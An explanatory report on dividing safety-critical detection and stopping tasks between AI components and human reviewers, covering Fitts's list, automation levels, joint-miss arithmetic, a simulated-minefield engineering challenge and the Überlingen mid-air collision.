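# Allocating safety-critical functions between AI components and human reviewers

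## What it means to allocate a safety function

In systems engineering, function allocation means deciding which person or machine performs each task in a system. The subject began with air traffic control in the mid-twentieth century, spread to nuclear power stations and factories, and now includes dividing work between AI models and human reviewers. Safety-critical functions are tasks whose failure can cause serious harm, such as noticing a hazard or halting an action. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role* (2025), a review of 123 papers with nuclear control rooms in mind, starts from the questions of whether safety requires complete automation and whether engineers can achieve it. Designers can seldom answer yes to both, so people and machines share most tasks.

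A car reversing out of a driveway is a simple example of such a division. Suppose the car has a rear camera and software that recognises people in the picture and is connected to the brakes. A child walks behind the car. Either the driver or the software has to detect the child, and one of them has to judge whether the shape is a child or a bin bag and whether it is in the car's path. The driver performs the action, which is reversing, and someone or something must be able to stop it. Designers can give the software detection alone, so that it sounds a tone for any object and leaves the rest to the driver. They can also let it judge, so that it sounds the tone only for people, or let it brake. If it can brake, they also have to decide whether the driver may override it by pressing harder on the accelerator, which is a question of authority that testing the camera can't answer.

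A component is any AI model or human reviewer that performs one of these tasks. Engineers describe a component that looks for hazards by its miss rate (or false-negative rate), which is the share of real hazards it lets through, and its false-alarm rate (or false-positive rate), which is the share of harmless cases it flags or blocks. Both rates describe the component on its own. The mission level concerns whether the whole system completes its task safely, for example whether the car leaves the driveway without hitting anyone. A camera with a very low miss rate can fail to make a car safer if its alarm sounds at every bin bag and the driver switches it off.

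### Fitts's list

The oldest method of allocation compares people and machines ability by ability. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951) lists the strengths of each. According to the list, people were better than the machines of the day at detecting faint light and sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a great deal of information and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly with smooth and precise force, repeating routine tasks, holding information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively (including calculation), and doing many things at once. A designer who applied the list literally would automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people.

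Some entries were based on experiments. Researchers blindfolded and disoriented pilots in flight, and once the pilots could see their instruments, they took 1.55 seconds on average to begin moving a control. A car reversing at 5 km/h covers two metres in about 1.4 seconds, so a driver who reacted that slowly would reach a child two metres away before touching the brake, however reliable the warning tone. The statements in other entries were, in the report's words, "little better than informed opinions".

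Parts of the Fitts list are now out of date. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) defends the list as a whole but concedes that machine learning now does a kind of inductive reasoning and that computers outdo people at face recognition under some conditions. Fitts warned in 1951 that nobody could foresee what engineers would build, and by 1962 he was calling the attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

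The main objection to these lists is that they compare people and machines at all, so updating the entries would not answer it. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, named after the shorthand for such lists ("men are better at, machines are better at"), Dekker and Woods (2002) argue that a list treats the machine as a substitute for a person in one task, when automation changes what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. A driver who has had the warning tone for a year may look over a shoulder less often, and a miss rate measured before the camera was installed then no longer describes that driver. Dekker and Woods would replace the question of who does what with the question of how people and machines can get along together. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, argue that this requires people to be able to see what the automation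 is doing and is about to do, and to redirect it when they recognise a need.

De Winter and Dodou reply that theories of this kind never specify whether to automate a given function. They treat the list as a scientific theory that explains how engineers have divided work, not as a guide to dividing it, and they say that critics have misread its purpose. The reply is fair, but it leaves the designer of a safety function without the guidance they need. The designer can easily find out whether the camera or the driver sees better in the dark, but it is much harder to find out how often the car hits someone when both are at work, and neither the list nor the advice about teamwork provides that number.

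### Levels of automation

A list assigns each task entirely to either a person or a machine. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank instead proposed a scale of ten levels, from a person who does everything to a machine that decides and acts without regard to the person. Two middle levels recur in safety work. At level 5 the machine acts once a person has approved, and at level 6 it acts unless a person intervenes within a set time. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role* gives their usual names as management by consent and management by exception, and reports that the papers under review overwhelmingly favoured this middle range.

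Levels 5 and 6 differ in practice when the person is distracted and does nothing. At level 5 the machine takes no action, and at level 6 it goes ahead. Which of these is safe depends on whether the action creates a hazard or removes one. Requiring approval protects a hospital when software proposes to delete its records, but it causes an accident when software proposes to brake for a child and nobody responds.

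Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens added in 2000 that a single level cannot describe a whole system. They divided a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and carrying out the decision) and gave each its own level. A car that only sounds a tone when it detects people is highly automated in the first two stages and hardly at all in the other two. The stages correspond roughly to detecting, judging and acting. Stopping has no stage of its own, and is easiest to treat as a further decision and action, with its own level, aimed at an action already under way. A car's software may have full power to brake but none to steer.

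The response to a burst steam generator tube in a nuclear plant involves several levels. According to *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role*, the reactor will probably shut down automatically, and the operator shuts it down by hand only if the automatic system fails. The operator then isolates the damaged generator by following a written procedure, whose steps the plant's designers could automate. Natural circulation cools the core without anyone acting. Allocations can also change during the work. In one scheme for assembling devices, a robot took over more of the tasks when the worker slowed down or made too many errors, and the worker got them back after recovering.

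Nearly all the papers in the review that discuss keeping people involved say that a person should keep the authority to decide in high-risk work. This agreement among designers and researchers is weaker evidence than it looks, because close to 40% of the papers describe purely qualitative schemes, with no metric behind the allocation, and about a quarter are quantitative. De Winter and Dodou had earlier complained that researchers had tested many of the newer allocation models only in laboratories. The case for levels 5 and 6 therefore rests more on argument than on accident rates.

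### What automation leaves to people

Part of that argument goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (1983), in which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the operator's role in a partly automated system. Designers automate most of the work and leave the operator whatever they could not automate, which in practice means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Watching is exhausting, and taking over requires skills that operators no longer maintain through ordinary work. Bainbridge concluded that operators of automated plants need more training than their predecessors because they must be ready for rare but crucial interventions.

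Much of this was already in the 1951 report, as de Winter and Dodou point out. Fitts warned that a pilot who relies on the autopilot may lose skill in manual control, and that a controller cannot decide intelligently in an emergency without having followed the traffic just before it. People given little to do become bored and inattentive and sometimes fall asleep. The report concluded that, as a rule, machines should monitor people, which still sounds odd beside modern discussions of human oversight. For example, it said equipment should make it impossible for a controller to assign two aircraft to the same block of space. Railways had long worked this way, with people moving the traffic along and mainly automatic devices guarding against collisions. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee that sponsored the report, expected readers to dispute the claim that people monitor badly, and he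 wanted experiments to settle it.

The reversing car with automatic brakes follows Fitts's rule, since the driver acts and the machine may stop the action. A car that parks itself while the driver supervises inverts the rule and gives the driver the duty that, according to the report, people perform worst. Organisations that cannot avoid such an arrangement try to maintain the supervisor's skill artificially. American airport screeners, for example, get training trials mixed in with the real bags so that they keep recognising objects that almost never appear.

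Bainbridge's operator may be too out of practice to help, but even a skilled operator may not look if the machine has reported nothing. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. It causes errors of omission, as when a driver does not turn round because no tone sounded, and errors of commission, as when a driver stops in traffic because of a false tone despite a clear view of an empty road behind. Errors of omission are especially damaging in a system with two checkers, because the person then misses the same hazards as the machine.

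### The arithmetic of two checkers

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) objects to judging an AI's safety as if it worked alone. It responds to LabSafety Bench, a test of AI models on laboratory hazards, whose makers concluded that current models were unsafe to deploy, in part because none scored above 70% in identifying hazards. Radpour imagines a laboratory researcher who finds 80% of hazards and an AI assistant that finds 70%. A hazard gets through only if both miss it, which is a joint miss. If their misses are independent, the two together let through 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of hazards, compared with 20% for the researcher alone.

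Multiplying the miss rates is correct only if the errors are independent, so that the AI is no likelier to miss a hazard that the researcher has missed than to miss any other. The general formula has a second term. Write *p* for the person's miss rate and *a* for the AI's:

joint miss rate = *p* × *a* + covariance

covariance = *r* × √( *p*(1 − *p*) × *a*(1 − *a*) )

Here *r* is the correlation between the two sets of misses, which is 0 when they are independent and rises as they coincide. For miss rates of 0.2 and 0.3 the square root comes to about 0.183. A correlation of 0.5 therefore adds about 0.09 to the product, and the joint miss rate is 15%. If the AI catches nothing that the person misses, the joint miss rate is 20% and the AI has added no protection at all. (The correlation is then about 0.76, the highest that these two miss rates permit.)

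Out of 1,000 hazards, the person misses 200, and the AI improves safety only if it finds some of those 200. It finds all 200 in the best case, 140 if the errors are independent, 48 if their correlation is 0.5, and none in the worst case. All of these outcomes are compatible with a person who scores 80% and an AI that scores 70%, so even careful measurements of each component leave the mission-level miss rate anywhere between 0 and 20%.

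A weaker AI can be the better choice if its errors are independent of the human reviewer's. Radpour also works out the case of an AI that finds only 60% of hazards. With independent errors, the AI and the person together miss 8% of hazards, compared with 15% when the AI finds 70% but tends to fail where the person fails. A buyer who compared the two AIs on a benchmark would pick the second, which leaves more hazards undetected.

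A person and an AI can miss the same hazards even if neither influences the other, because some hazards are hard for both. Suppose half the hazards are easy, and the person misses 5% of them and the AI 10%. The other half are hard, and the person misses 35% and the AI 50%. Overall, the person misses 20% and the AI 30%. If their errors are independent within each half, both miss the same hazard 9% of the time, whereas multiplying the overall rates would give 6%. Automation bias raises the joint miss rate further.

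Radpour calls correlated errors the most dangerous regime but expects few of them where the AI acts as an adviser, arguing that software does not tire, get tunnel vision in an emergency or grow used to a risk after months of routine. That is a good reason to expect independent errors where the person fails through a lapse of attention, but not where the hazard leaves little trace for anyone to notice. The 6% is also a projection from multiplied miss rates; Radpour did not observe any researcher and AI working together. As supporting evidence, the paper cites a clinical result in which AI support for doctors cut diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%, a real gain that still left more than half of the original error rate.

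The formula also assumes that whoever finds a hazard gets something done about it. If the AI can only advise, the outcome depends on the person's trust, meaning how much they rely on the AI. Suppose that, in the independent case, the researcher acts on only half of the AI's correct warnings about hazards the researcher had overlooked. The AI's warnings then lead to action on 70 of the 200 overlooked hazards instead of 140, and 13% of all hazards get through, even though neither party's detection rate has changed.

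### Parallel checks and sequences

These figures all describe a parallel check, in which both parties examine every case and either can stop the action. Many real arrangements are sequences, in which the second party sees only what the first passes on. Suppose the AI screens every case and sends the person only those it flags as suspicious, and the action goes ahead unless the person confirms the danger. A hazard then gets through if either misses it. The overall miss rate is *p* + *a* minus the joint miss rate, so the same two components perform very differently than they do in parallel.

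| Relation between the errors | Parallel check: hazards that get through | Sequence: hazards that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 6% | 44% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 15% | 35% |
| AI catches nothing the person misses | 20% | 30% |

When the AI and the person tend to miss the same hazards, the parallel check catches fewer hazards and the sequence catches more, because the person cannot lose a hazard that the AI has already lost. Even at its best, the sequence misses 30% of hazards, which is more than the person would miss working alone.

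Designers still choose sequences because they produce fewer false alarms and require less human attention. Suppose the person wrongly flags 5% of harmless cases and the AI 10%, independently of each other. Among 10,000 harmless cases, the parallel check would stop 1,450 and the sequence 50. The sequence would also give the person 1,000 harmless cases to read instead of 10,000. In many workplaces nobody has time to read 10,000, so designers need some rule for which cases the AI should escalate to a person. Radpour treats a false alarm as mere friction compared with the catastrophe of a missed hazard. That ranking is often right for a single case. Over a working day, though, the same person has to handle all the false alarms, and the 80% detection rate depends on that person staying alert. A reviewer who has dismissed several hundred false alarms may well find fewer than 80% of the hazards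 that follow.

When the AI checks first and the person second, how to calculate the joint miss rate depends on which cases the AI passes on. If the AI blocks what it classes as dangerous and sends everything else to the person, the person still sees every hazard the AI missed, so the joint miss rate is that of the parallel check. If the AI clears what it classes as safe and sends on only the rest, nobody reviews the hazards it missed.

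## Crossing a simulated minefield with an unreliable detector

Engineers who cannot improve a detector can still decide who uses it, where, and with what backup. Student teams from seven American universities worked on this problem in the Trusted AI Systems Engineering Challenge between the summer of 2024 and the spring of 2025. They had to route troops through a simulated minefield using an AI mine detector and a human expert, both unreliable, and they could improve neither. The Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC), a federally funded network of universities, ran the competition for the US Department of Defense and the Army's armaments centre. SERC's *Trusted Artificial Intelligence Challenge for Armaments Systems Engineering* (2024) reports that Peter Beling, who led the competition, told a workshop that the teams could do anything "to manage the circumstances except improve the AI".

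### Operation Safe Passage

In the mission, Operation Safe Passage, a drone films the ground ahead and the AI estimates from the footage whether each stretch holds a mine. The expert can study the same footage and is slower than the AI but more accurate in some conditions. An unmanned ground vehicle then drives the chosen route and clears the mines so that troops can follow. The teams had to decide whose judgement would direct the vehicle.

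The minefield was a 10-by-10 grid of squares with rocky, sandy, grassy, wooded and swampy ground, according to SERC's briefing of the same title (2024). The Army had recorded how well the AI and the expert found mines at two locations, by day and by night. For the early rounds, the organisers assumed that the ground vehicle detected and cleared every mine it met, so a mistake about a square caused delay but no deaths.

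In the summer round, the teams worked on paper, using invented accuracy figures. In the autumn, they received a simulator, wrote their decision rules as code and got back a log of every action and result. An enhanced version replaced the invented figures with estimates from the Army's tests and laid the mines as an Army field manual prescribes, in lines with safe crossing points and scattered extra mines. The spring round added more sensors and made the mines lethal.

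The main difficulty is that the AI's accuracy varies widely between squares. INCOSE's *INSIGHT* (2026), the magazine of the International Council on Systems Engineering, reproduces the invented accuracy figures for all 100 squares. The average is about 82%, but hardly any square is near it. The AI is right at least 94% of the time in 58 squares, including all those in the last three columns, but only 56% or 57% of the time in 19 others, which is little better than chance. A vehicle that can keep to the last three columns effectively has a 95% accurate detector without any retraining.

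### What the teams built

The University of Virginia's team used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulation and learns from rewards and penalties, to route the drone and the ground vehicle. The rewards depended on distance to the goal, scanning and encounters with hazards. Because a learned policy is hard to interpret, the team added two measures that an operator could read: the share of the vehicle's moves into squares where detection accuracy was below 50%, and the average predicted accuracy of the squares scanned around the vehicle. The 50% threshold is lenient because no square on the first-round grid falls below it, so a route through the squares with 56% accuracy would get a perfect score on the first measure.

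In the undergraduate thesis *Trusted Artificial Intelligence in Life-Critical and High-Risk Environments*, Durham, a member of that team, describes the AI and the expert as two independent predictors that the environment affects differently. The different effects are plausible, but independence is doubtful because the expert looks at the drone's video, and neither the expert nor the AI can detect a mine that the camera fails to capture. This shared footage is a reason to expect a positive covariance term in the joint-miss formula.

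Purdue's team used a program to vary how the work was divided between the expert and the AI. The program used a method called a multi-armed bandit, mostly choosing divisions that had done well and occasionally testing others. It ended up favouring the expert on rocky and swampy ground and the AI on sandy and wooded ground.

Old Dominion's team built a simulator that displayed the AI's confidence, adjusted for terrain, before the system acted. Stevens Institute ran its route planner through thousands of randomised scenarios, compared it with a human-only baseline and kept logs so that people could review the AI's decisions after the mission. INCOSE reports that the planner was more efficient and resilient than the baseline but does not say by how much. Virginia Tech extended the V-model, a standard engineering diagram that pairs each design stage with a testing stage, to include trust requirements,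 user workshops, monitoring in operation and procedures for restoring trust after a failure. This kind of process work gives evidence of how carefully engineers built a system, but only indirect evidence of how often the system leaves a mine behind.

The University of Arizona's team, which did not take part in the final round, asked most directly what a successful crossing would be. Cornejo, Salado and colleagues, in *Trusted AI SE*, define three measures for the whole mission:

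- the time needed to declare a path clear, which must stay under a limit;
- the likelihood that a path declared clear really is clear, which must reach a minimum;
- trustworthiness, which must be high enough for the soldiers to believe that the path is safe.

Only the first measure was explicit in the task. The third is closer to what this report calls trust, since it concerns the soldiers' belief, and a path can satisfy it while failing the second. Because each measure has its own limit, a quick crossing can't compensate for a path that is probably mined.

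Cornejo and colleagues also considered where the soldiers should be while the vehicle works. The soldiers could wait until the whole path was clear, walk with the vehicle or follow some squares behind. Their position changes how many people a missed mine can hurt, but not how often mines are missed. The team also allowed for an enemy who might distort a prediction, insert a false message that a square is clear or cut a communication link.

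The Arizona team simulated each combination of mission plan and architecture 100 times. That is enough runs to expose a bad combination but too few to rank good ones. If a combination fails on 5% of crossings, 100 runs will usually produce one to nine failures, and distinguishing a 4% failure rate from a 6% one takes nearly 2,000 runs of each combination.

### Oversight, delegation and teaming

Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), of George Washington University, studied how a person and an AI can share a task. In *Architecting Human-AI Systems for Effective Collaboration and Oversight*, they define a human-AI architecture as the allocation of tasks together with the relationship between the parties. Two systems can therefore give the same task to the same AI but differ in who may interrupt whom.

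Singh's dissertation, *Why Architectures that Ignore Humans Fail to Satisfy Policy Objectives*, divides these relationships into oversight, delegation and teaming. Under oversight, one party does the work and the other chooses when to intervene. The AI might classify every road while the expert watches and can overrule it. Under delegation, the party doing the work decides when to hand some of it over, so the AI would call the expert when it was unsure. In teaming, both have to act. For example, the expert might always take the rocky ground and the AI the sandy ground. The split can be fixed or change during the mission.

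Each relationship also works in reverse. In automatic emergency braking, a machine oversees the driver, and a driver who switches on adaptive cruise control delegates part of the driving. Intervention can be direct, like braking, or indirect, like a warning tone.

The important difference for safety between oversight and delegation is who must notice that something is wrong. An expert overseeing the AI must be attentive enough to spot a bad classification, whereas an AI that delegates must detect its own uncertainty. Mandatory approval falls between these categories. The dissertation counts it as direct oversight, but *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) groups it with teaming because the system cannot proceed until both the human and the AI have acted.

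### Testing the architectures

*Understanding the Tradeoffs of Human-AI System Architecting*, by Singh and Szajnfarber, describes an early simulation in which the AI takes 1 minute to assess a stretch of road and the human expert takes 30. The vehicle needs 20 minutes to travel the stretch and another 40 if it meets a mine. With the AI alone, the vehicle avoided every mine in 80% of runs, and those runs took 67 minutes. It hit one mine in 18.4% of runs and two in 1.6%. With the expert alone, it never hit a mine.

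Singh and Szajnfarber then added an approver, who spent 5 minutes considering the AI's confidence and reassigned a stretch to the expert if the AI was no better than guessing. With this arrangement, the vehicle also hit no mines and took 101.8 minutes on average. The time saved is unclear because the slides list the expert's time working alone as 137 minutes in a chart and 212 in a summary table, which makes the saving either about a quarter or just over half. The lack of mine hits is also weak evidence about real crossings, because the simulated expert never let the vehicle hit one.

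In their later simulation, published in INCOSE's magazine, the expert can make mistakes. Combining seven ways of classifying roads with three ways of choosing a route gives 21 architectures. For each classification, the simulation draws an accuracy from a range that depends on the terrain. One of the seven classification methods is a fixed team, which assigns each type of terrain to either the expert or the AI.

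| Terrain | AI accuracy | Expert accuracy | Who classifies in the fixed team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grassy | 65–75% | 75–85% | Expert |
| Rocky | 55–75% | 70–85% | Expert |
| Sandy | 80–85% | 70–80% | AI |
| Swampy | 60–70% | 65–70% | AI |
| Wooded | 55–75% | 65–75% | AI |

The AI classifies more accurately than the expert only on sand. Assigning it the swamp and the woods too sacrifices some accuracy for speed and reduces the expert's workload. That may be sensible, but comparing their abilities would not have led to that allocation. Purdue's program assigned the swamp to the expert.

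Accuracy is also an awkward measure for this purpose because it does not separate misses from false alarms. In the tests of map size, a quarter of the roads held a mine. A detector that always answered "clear" would miss every mine but still be right 75% of the time, which matches the AI's best accuracy on every terrain except sand.

Singh and Szajnfarber used the simulation to test two kinds of change, the first of which was scale. They enlarged the map from 5 by 5 nodes to 15 by 15 and made the expert tire, lowering the bottom of the accuracy range by 0.3% and the top by 0.2% with every decision, up to a cap. If those are percentage points, an expert who starts at 75–85% on grass falls to 63–77% after 40 decisions. The middle of that range is 70%, the same as the AI's accuracy, so the original reason for giving grass to the expert no longer applies.

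On the larger maps, the vehicle hit disproportionately more mines when the expert did all the classifying or had to approve the AI's work. The fixed team still performed fairly well. The size of the fatigue effect is an assumption, so the simulation isn't evidence that people tire at this rate. It does show that the same fatigue reduces performance much more in some arrangements than in others.

The second change was terrain. Moving from a mixed map to one with a single terrain disrupted the fixed team's division of work, because the AI does all the work on an all-sand map and the expert does it all on an all-grass map. Singh and Szajnfarber compared all 210 pairs of architectures. Moving to sand affected crossing time differently for the two architectures in 161 pairs, while moving to woodland did so in only 52. Across the six maps, mean crossing time varied by 232 minutes under the steadiest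 architecture and by 954 minutes under the least steady. No architecture was fastest on every map, and none was safest on every map.

Results also depended on who classified first. They were among the steadiest across terrains when the expert went first and called on the AI if in doubt, and among the most variable when the AI went first and called on the expert. Both use the same expert and the same AI, so testing either component alone would not distinguish the two arrangements.

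Route choice involves a judgement about risk that is easy to overlook. If *c* is the AI's confidence that a road is clear, the automatic route planner calculates

expected time = *c* × travel time + (1 − *c*) × (travel time + clearing time)

and picks the road with the lowest value that still makes progress. A straight road takes 20 minutes, a diagonal one 28.28, and removing a mine takes 60. A straight road that is 90% likely to be clear therefore has an expected time of 26 minutes, and the planner prefers it to a diagonal road that is certainly clear. It accepts a one in ten chance of a mine to save about two minutes. That is reasonable if a mine is only a delay, as it is in this simulation, but with soldiers walking beside the vehicle it would be indefensible. A human selector in the same simulation ranks roads by safety as well as progress.

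Some of the simulation's other assumptions are optimistic. Both classifiers have an exact estimate of their own accuracy, whereas real AI models often give wrong answers with high confidence, as Singh and Szajnfarber point out. The simulation also assumes that an expert is always available. As a counterexample, they cite the power cuts in San Francisco that stalled many of Waymo's driverless taxis at once, when the company had fewer remote helpers than vehicles.

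The label "human approver" can also mislead, because it refers to a different rule in each version. In Singh and Szajnfarber's 2025 version, the approver demands less confidence after each correct decision by the AI and 20% more after the vehicle hits a mine. In the 2026 version, the approver becomes more lenient with every decision because of fatigue. A result for one rule may not hold for the other.

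### A path of twenty cells

A simpler, made-up example shows how the parts combine. Suppose a path has 20 cells, each with a 10% chance of holding a mine. The AI misses 10% of mines and takes 1 minute per cell. The expert misses 3% and takes 10 minutes per cell. The vehicle clears any cell that either of them flags, and the example ignores false alarms.

With the AI alone, each cell has a 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% chance of holding a mine that isn't removed. The chance that at least one of the 20 cells on the path does is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. With the expert alone, the chance is 0.3% per cell and about 6% for the path.

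If the AI checks every cell and the expert checks only the five cells the AI is least certain about, the expert's review takes 50 minutes. The AI misses an average of 0.2 mines per path. If those five cells hold 80% of the AI's misses, they account for 0.16 of the missed mines, and the other fifteen cells account for 0.04. The expert misses 3% of the 0.16, so an average of about 0.045 mines remain per path, and the chance of leaving at least one is about 4%.

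| Arrangement | Time | Chance of leaving a mine |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 20 minutes | 18% |
| Expert alone | 200 minutes | 6% |
| Expert checks the five least certain cells | 70 minutes | 4% |
| The same, but the expert catches only half of the AI's misses there | 70 minutes | 11% |
| Expert checks five cells at random | 70 minutes | 14% |

The combination does better than the expert alone and takes about a third of the time. Most of the remaining risk lies in the fifteen cells that the expert never sees, so a better expert would hardly help. Even a perfect expert would only reduce the share of paths with a remaining mine from 4.4% to 3.9%. Making the AI better at identifying the cells it is likely to get wrong would help much more. If the five cells the expert checks held 90% of the AI's misses, the figure would fall to 2.5%, with both miss rates unchanged. If the AI's uncertainty were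 unrelated to its misses, the expert would in effect be checking five random cells, and 14% of paths would still have a mine.

Shared blind spots alone can't produce the 11% in the table. An expert who misses 3% of all mines misses 0.06 per path on average. Even if every one of those were in one of the five cells and the AI had missed it too, the expert would still catch more than 60% of the AI's misses there. The chance of leaving a mine would then be about 10%, which is already worse than the expert alone. To catch only half of the AI's misses, the expert must have become worse than the 3% measured in solo work, perhaps by hurrying or through automation bias. A test of the expert working alone would not reveal this decline.

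### Trust in the parts and in the crossing

Trust in a component depends on an estimate of at least three qualities. Capability is how well it does its task. Predictability is how far one can tell in advance where it will do well or badly. Integrity is whether its output is genuine, meaning that nobody has tampered with it and that it does not hide the component's uncertainty. The Virginia team took a similar definition of trust from an Army leadership manual: "reliance upon others, confidence in their abilities, and consistency in behavior". That definition covers capability and predictability but not tampering, which the Arizona team took into account.

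The 20-cell example illustrates all three properties. The AI's capability is its 10% miss rate, and its predictability is the 80% of misses that fall in the cells it marks as uncertain. An attack on integrity could increase the risk without changing either. If an enemy scrambled the list of cells on its way to the expert, the chance of leaving a mine would rise from 4% to 14%. A commander who asked only for the two miss rates would not detect the attack.

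According to Saliba (2025), in *Trusted Artificial Intelligence Challenge for Systems Engineering*, the challenge's stated aim was to build systems that behave in a trustworthy way out of less trustworthy components. For detection, the example supports the idea that a system can be more trustworthy than its weakest component. The AI is the weaker detector, yet adding it to five checks by the expert gives a safer path than the expert achieves alone in 200 minutes, because each detector can find mines that the other misses.

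Clearing the mines is different because no other component can make up for the vehicle's failures. If the vehicle removed only 90% of the mines that the AI and the expert find, perfect detection would still leave a mine on 18% of paths, and the best arrangement in the table would leave one on about 21% instead of 4%. The weakest component does limit the system when every success depends on it. The early rounds of the challenge did not include this case because their ground vehicle never failed.

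Trust is harder to measure than to define, because what people say about a system and what they do with it can differ. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), participants rated their trust in an AI and chose whether to delegate to it fully, verify its work or reject its help. They delegated fully in 48 of 392 trials. In 79% of the trials with high trust ratings, they still verified its work or rejected its help. People can also rely on a system too much. INCOSE describes a 2016 experiment in which participants in a simulated emergency followed an unreliable robot guide past clearly marked exits. A soldier's trust rating for a cleared path would therefore be weak evidence of whether the soldier would walk down it, and it would provide no evidence that the path was clear.

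The challenge scores were even less closely tied to results in the minefield. Judges rated their agreement with twelve positive statements about each team's work on a seven-point scale, for example that its methods were novel, feasible, clear or useful for building trust. The organisers dropped each team's highest and lowest scores, and Saliba adds that they counted only judges from the sponsor and from industry, to remove academic bias. None of the statements concerned how many mines a team's system had missed or how many simulated soldiers had crossed alive.

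INCOSE's account names Virginia among the top performers, but some of its authors were insiders. According to Durham, its first author, Sami Saliba, had been on the Virginia team. The co-authors include Szajnfarber and one of the Virginia team's advisers. SERC's *Research Highlight* (2025) concludes that explicit trust requirements and design sessions with users were essential practices across all the teams. But every team it describes used both practices, so the competition offers no comparison with a team that didn't.

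## Aircraft collision avoidance and the Überlingen accident

On the night of 1 July 2002, the crew of a Russian passenger jet received opposite instructions and had seconds to choose between them. A controller on the ground told them to descend, while the collision-avoidance equipment in their cockpit issued an instruction to climb. They descended and collided with a cargo jet near the German town of Überlingen, and all 71 people on the two aircraft died. In the minefield simulations, the expert and the AI could disagree about a square, but nobody had to choose between opposite instructions within seconds.

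The equipment used no machine learning. Engineers had written its thresholds and rules by hand, and in this encounter the rules worked as intended.

### How the equipment works

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of air traffic control. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German accident investigators' account of the collision, describes how it operates. TCAS sends a radio query to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply automatically with their altitude. The delay before the reply gives the distance, and a directional antenna gives the bearing. From successive replies, the computer works out how quickly the aircraft are converging, and every second it recalculates

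time to closest approach ≈ distance ÷ closing speed

Thirty-six seconds before they collided that night, the two jets were 7.11 nautical miles apart and closing at about 710 knots. Dividing that distance by that speed also gives 36 seconds.

Above 20,000 feet, TCAS first alerts pilots about 48 seconds before closest approach, when a synthetic voice calls "traffic, traffic" so that they look for the other aircraft. At about 35 seconds, if the predicted vertical gap is too small, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb". The computers on the two aircraft coordinate by radio so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. TCAS avoids making the flight paths cross, so the Boeing 757 cargo jet, which was about 50 feet lower than the Tupolev 154 passenger jet, was told to descend.

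The pilot then has five seconds to switch off the autopilot and begin the manoeuvre by hand. Of the four stages of automation, the machine performs the first three, including the decision, and the pilot carries out the action.

### The last six minutes

Controllers in Zurich were responsible for this airspace. Two were on duty, but one had gone to rest at about 21:15 (all times are UTC, two hours behind local time), a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Technicians were working on the system, so the radar was running in a fallback mode without its visual conflict warning, and the main telephone lines were off. The remaining controller did not realise that the warning was missing. BFU estimates that it would have alerted him about two and a half minutes before the collision.

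The Boeing reached 36,000 feet at 21:29:50. Twenty-one seconds later, the Tupolev's crew called Zurich. Their aircraft was at the same altitude, 64 nautical miles from the Boeing and on a crossing course. The controller did not notice the conflict. He was also guiding a delayed Airbus towards Friedrichshafen from a second workstation, on a different frequency, and tried seven times to telephone the airport on a faulty backup line. At 21:33:24 an alarm went off at the neighbouring control centre in Karlsruhe, where controllers tried eleven times to call Zurich without getting through.

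| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Both crews hear "traffic, traffic". The Boeing's copilot has just left his seat. |
| 21:34:49 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet because of crossing traffic. |
| 21:34:56 | As he finishes, the Tupolev's pilot pushes the nose down. At the same moment, TCAS issues a climb to the Tupolev and a descent to the Boeing. |
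| 21:34:58 | The Boeing's captain switches off the autopilot and starts down. |
| 21:34:59 | A copilot on the Tupolev points out the climb advisory. The instructor in command answers that the controller is guiding them down. |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction, then wrongly says that the other aircraft is on the Tupolev's right. |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS calls for a faster descent in the Boeing. |
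| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent by radio. The controller, back with the Airbus, does not hear it. |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS calls for a faster climb in the Tupolev, and the copilot repeats it aloud. |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

The copilot who twice pointed out the TCAS advisory was sitting behind the others and had no assigned role on the flight. The BFU believes that the crew would have followed the advisory if the controller had not spoken first.

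### Either warning would have worked alone

Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, simulated the encounter for the investigators. TCAS had behaved as designed, and its first pair of advisories would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them. Testing the equipment alone would therefore have revealed no fault.

The controller's instruction would also have prevented the collision if the Boeing had stayed level. It came at least a minute too late to preserve the prescribed separation, but the Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time the paths crossed, which would have taken it well beneath the Boeing.

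The outcome depended on the combination, as a rough calculation from the flight data shows. The Boeing took 12 seconds to reach the required vertical speed of 1,500 feet a minute. An aircraft that responded this way and never received the call for a steeper manoeuvre would move about 700 feet vertically in the time available.

| Tupolev | Boeing | Approximate vertical gap at the crossing |
|---|---|---|
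| Climbs, following TCAS | Descends, following TCAS | 1,400 feet |
| Descends, following the controller | Stays level | 1,100 feet |
| Stays level | Descends, following TCAS | 700 feet |
| Descends, following the controller | Descends, following TCAS | None |

The joint-miss formula cannot describe this failure, because the controller and TCAS both detected the hazard in time to avoid a collision. A parallel check is safe only if the responses to its warnings are compatible.

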